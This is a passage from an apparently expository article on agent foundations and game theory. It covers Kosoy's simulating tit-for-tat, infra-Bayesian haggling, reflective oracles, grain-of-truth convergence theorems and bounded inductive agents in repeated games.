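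Kosoy's analogue of tit-for-tat starts by displaying "cooperate" and simulates the other program. Once the simulation starts producing answers, tit-for-tat displays those answers instead. Two copies of this program cooperate throughout. They avoid the endless regress that arises in matching pennies because each always has an answer ready and needs only the other's earlier answers to update it.

Suppose the simulation runs ten steps behind the real program and ε is 0.01. A program that always defects against Kosoy's gets 5 if the game ends within the first ten steps (a probability of about 9.6%) and 1 otherwise. It averages about 1.38, compared with 3 for cooperating. If ε were 0.1, it would average about 3.6, which is better than cooperating. No pattern of defection does better than cooperating as long as the game has at least a 2/3 chance of continuing for ten more steps. The pair of programs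 is then a Nash equilibrium, which agrees with Kosoy's claim that it is one when the game is likely to last long enough.

This argument works only if the delay is fixed. If simulating one step takes two, the delay keeps growing, and a program can exploit it by defecting late. With ε at 0.01, a program that cooperates for 138 steps and then defects earns about 3.25. It gets 3 if the game ends by then (probability about 3/4) and 5 if the game ends in the next 138 steps. Kosoy's claim therefore holds only if programs can simulate each other almost in real time.

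Kosoy suggested limiting each program to a fixed amount of memory, apart from its access to the other program. A computer could then also run any pair in a fixed amount of memory. To let agents learn, she proposed pairing them from a large population for single games and showing each the other's source code. Over many games, the agents could learn what different kinds of code do. She preferred this to having agents try to prove theorems about each other's code.

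### Haggling between infra-Bayesian agents

On AXRP in 2022, Filan asked Kosoy about games in which players have each other's source code. She replied that she did not really have a good solution yet for problems with several agents. She expected one to come from the ordinary theory, in which the agent has a clear boundary, without needing the physicalist version. She made an exception for agents that bargain without any physical contact, such as agents in different universes.

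*Infra-Bayesian haggling* later developed an idea of Kosoy's for repeated games. Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the others, and each hypothesis is a small machine that specifies which moves are possible in each of its states. The list includes total ignorance, so at least one hypothesis always survives. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Keep the hypotheses that fit everything it has seen.
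2. Among these, find the ones that guarantee the highest payoff.
3. Choose one of them at random, in proportion to its prior probability.
4. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until an observation refutes it, then start again.

The agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis but chooses between hypotheses optimistically. If a hypothesis on its list is true, a sufficiently patient agent earns at least about what that hypothesis guarantees. The proof requires that the agent can always return to the starting state of any hypothesis. This excludes opponents that never forgive a defection, such as those in the grain-of-truth example.

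In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents start with the hypothesis that the other will cooperate while they defect, since this guarantees a payoff of 5. Both defect, which refutes both hypotheses. They gradually move to hypotheses that guarantee less, until each would settle for about 3.

The two agents still have to start cooperating at the same time, so some of their hypotheses involve a "password", a sequence of moves after which the other agent will cooperate as long as the first one does. If both agents happen to complete their passwords in the same round, both start cooperating and neither hypothesis fails again. An agent with fewer ambitious hypotheses lowers its demands sooner and is likely to settle for less.

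The article conjectures that either two such agents end up near a Pareto-optimal outcome, where neither can do better unless the other does worse, or one of them falls back on the payoff it can guarantee alone. With three agents, two can reach an agreement that satisfies them both and stop bargaining, even when another outcome would be just as good for them and better for the third.

Only the payoff guarantee has a proof. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Kosoy called the argument for Pareto-optimal outcomes "pretty informal" and said it was not yet a rigorous conjecture. She considers it an open question whether good learning by each agent is enough for reliable cooperation or whether agents must meet extra requirements. Strong guarantees may exist only between agents of the same type.

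### Reflective oracles

Agents that share a reflective oracle are an example of agents of the same type. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about random programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. If M^O is the program M with access to the oracle O, the oracle must satisfy

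$$\Pr(M^O = 1) > p \ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p) = 1$$

$$\Pr(M^O = 0) > 1-p \ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p) = 0$$

If the probability of a 1 is exactly p, neither condition applies and the oracle may answer at random. The same can happen when M might never halt, because the probabilities of 0 and 1 then add up to less than 1.

This freedom prevents contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answered "yes" 60% of the time, the program would output 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle would have to answer "no" every time. The only consistent oracle answers "yes" exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and either answer is allowed.

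In matching pennies, two players can each ask the oracle which side the other is more likely to show, then play the winning response. If the second player were more likely to show heads, the first would always show heads, so the second would always show tails, a contradiction. Each must therefore show heads with probability 1/2. Both players have accurate beliefs about each other and play the equilibrium strategy, although neither intended to randomise.

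No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that a limit-computable one exists. A program can produce approximations that converge to this oracle's answers, without ever showing how close they are. The program builds partial oracles that answer only the first few questions to limited precision. It tests them by running the programs the questions are about for a limited time, and goes back a step when it can't extend a partial oracle consistently.

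Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to solve the grain-of-truth problem for a large class of strategies, which contains every computable strategy and the best replies of Bayesian players whose priors cover the class. Their paper corrects and extends the 2016 work, which had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

They prove two convergence theorems. In a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with priors over this class converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. The second theorem covers players who know neither their opponents nor the game. Bayesian players can fail here, because they may avoid an action that looks dangerous under their prior and so never discover that it was safe. The theorem therefore uses Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a hypothesis at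 random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Players who do this also converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

Neither theorem ensures cooperation, because a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has equilibria in which both players always defect.

Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to an agent's beliefs about itself. An ordinary planner compares whole sequences of future actions. Their self-predictive agent instead forecasts what it will do later and chooses its present action accordingly. The oracle lets the agent's beliefs about its own policy be consistent with that policy. An infra-Bayesian agent with total ignorance about its own policy has no such forecast.

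Kosoy objects that agents using reflective oracles have to agree on one in advance. Many oracles satisfy the definition. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each asks which side of the road the other will take and takes the same side. One reflective oracle answers "left" to both, and another answers "right" to both. Both oracles are consistent, but if each driver consults a different one, they choose different sides and both predictions are wrong. The definition only ensures correct answers about programs that use the same oracle. Infra-Bayesian agents do not have to share an oracle or a prior, although their guarantees are weaker.

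### Bounded inductive agents in games

The bounded inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues don't need an oracle either. They judge a hypothesis by whether they get the reward it predicts. Another player is just part of what determines that reward, so they can learn from a game without modeling their opponent.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents' behaviour depends on how their tests of hypotheses are related. Two copies of the same deterministic agent with the same inputs always make the same choice. A hypothesis that recommends cooperation and predicts a reward of 3 is therefore always right, while defection earns only 1. The agents must eventually expect at least 3 and may not overestimate in the long run, so they must cooperate in almost every round.

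Two different agents may test defection at unrelated times. If the other agent usually cooperates, testing a hypothesis that recommends defection and estimates a reward of 4.9 will usually yield 5. The hypothesis builds up a good record and the agent starts to defect, so lasting cooperation isn't possible. The agent is still guaranteed an average reward of at least 1, because defecting never yields less.

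Both kinds of outcome are consistent with the theory. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for their agents. In game theory, a folk theorem shows that a wide range of outcomes is possible in repeated play, as long as each player gets more than it could secure alone. As with infra-Bayesian haggling, the outcome two agents reach depends on details of how they learn.

In matching pennies, the outcome depends on the agents' computing power. An agent of this kind needs more computing time than its hypotheses do, so if two agents have equal time, neither can test the other's program as a hypothesis. If each finds the other's choices indistinguishable from coin tosses, both win half the rounds. But an opponent with enough extra time could run the agent's program before every round and win nearly all of them, unless the agent had a source of random bits that the opponent couldn't predict.
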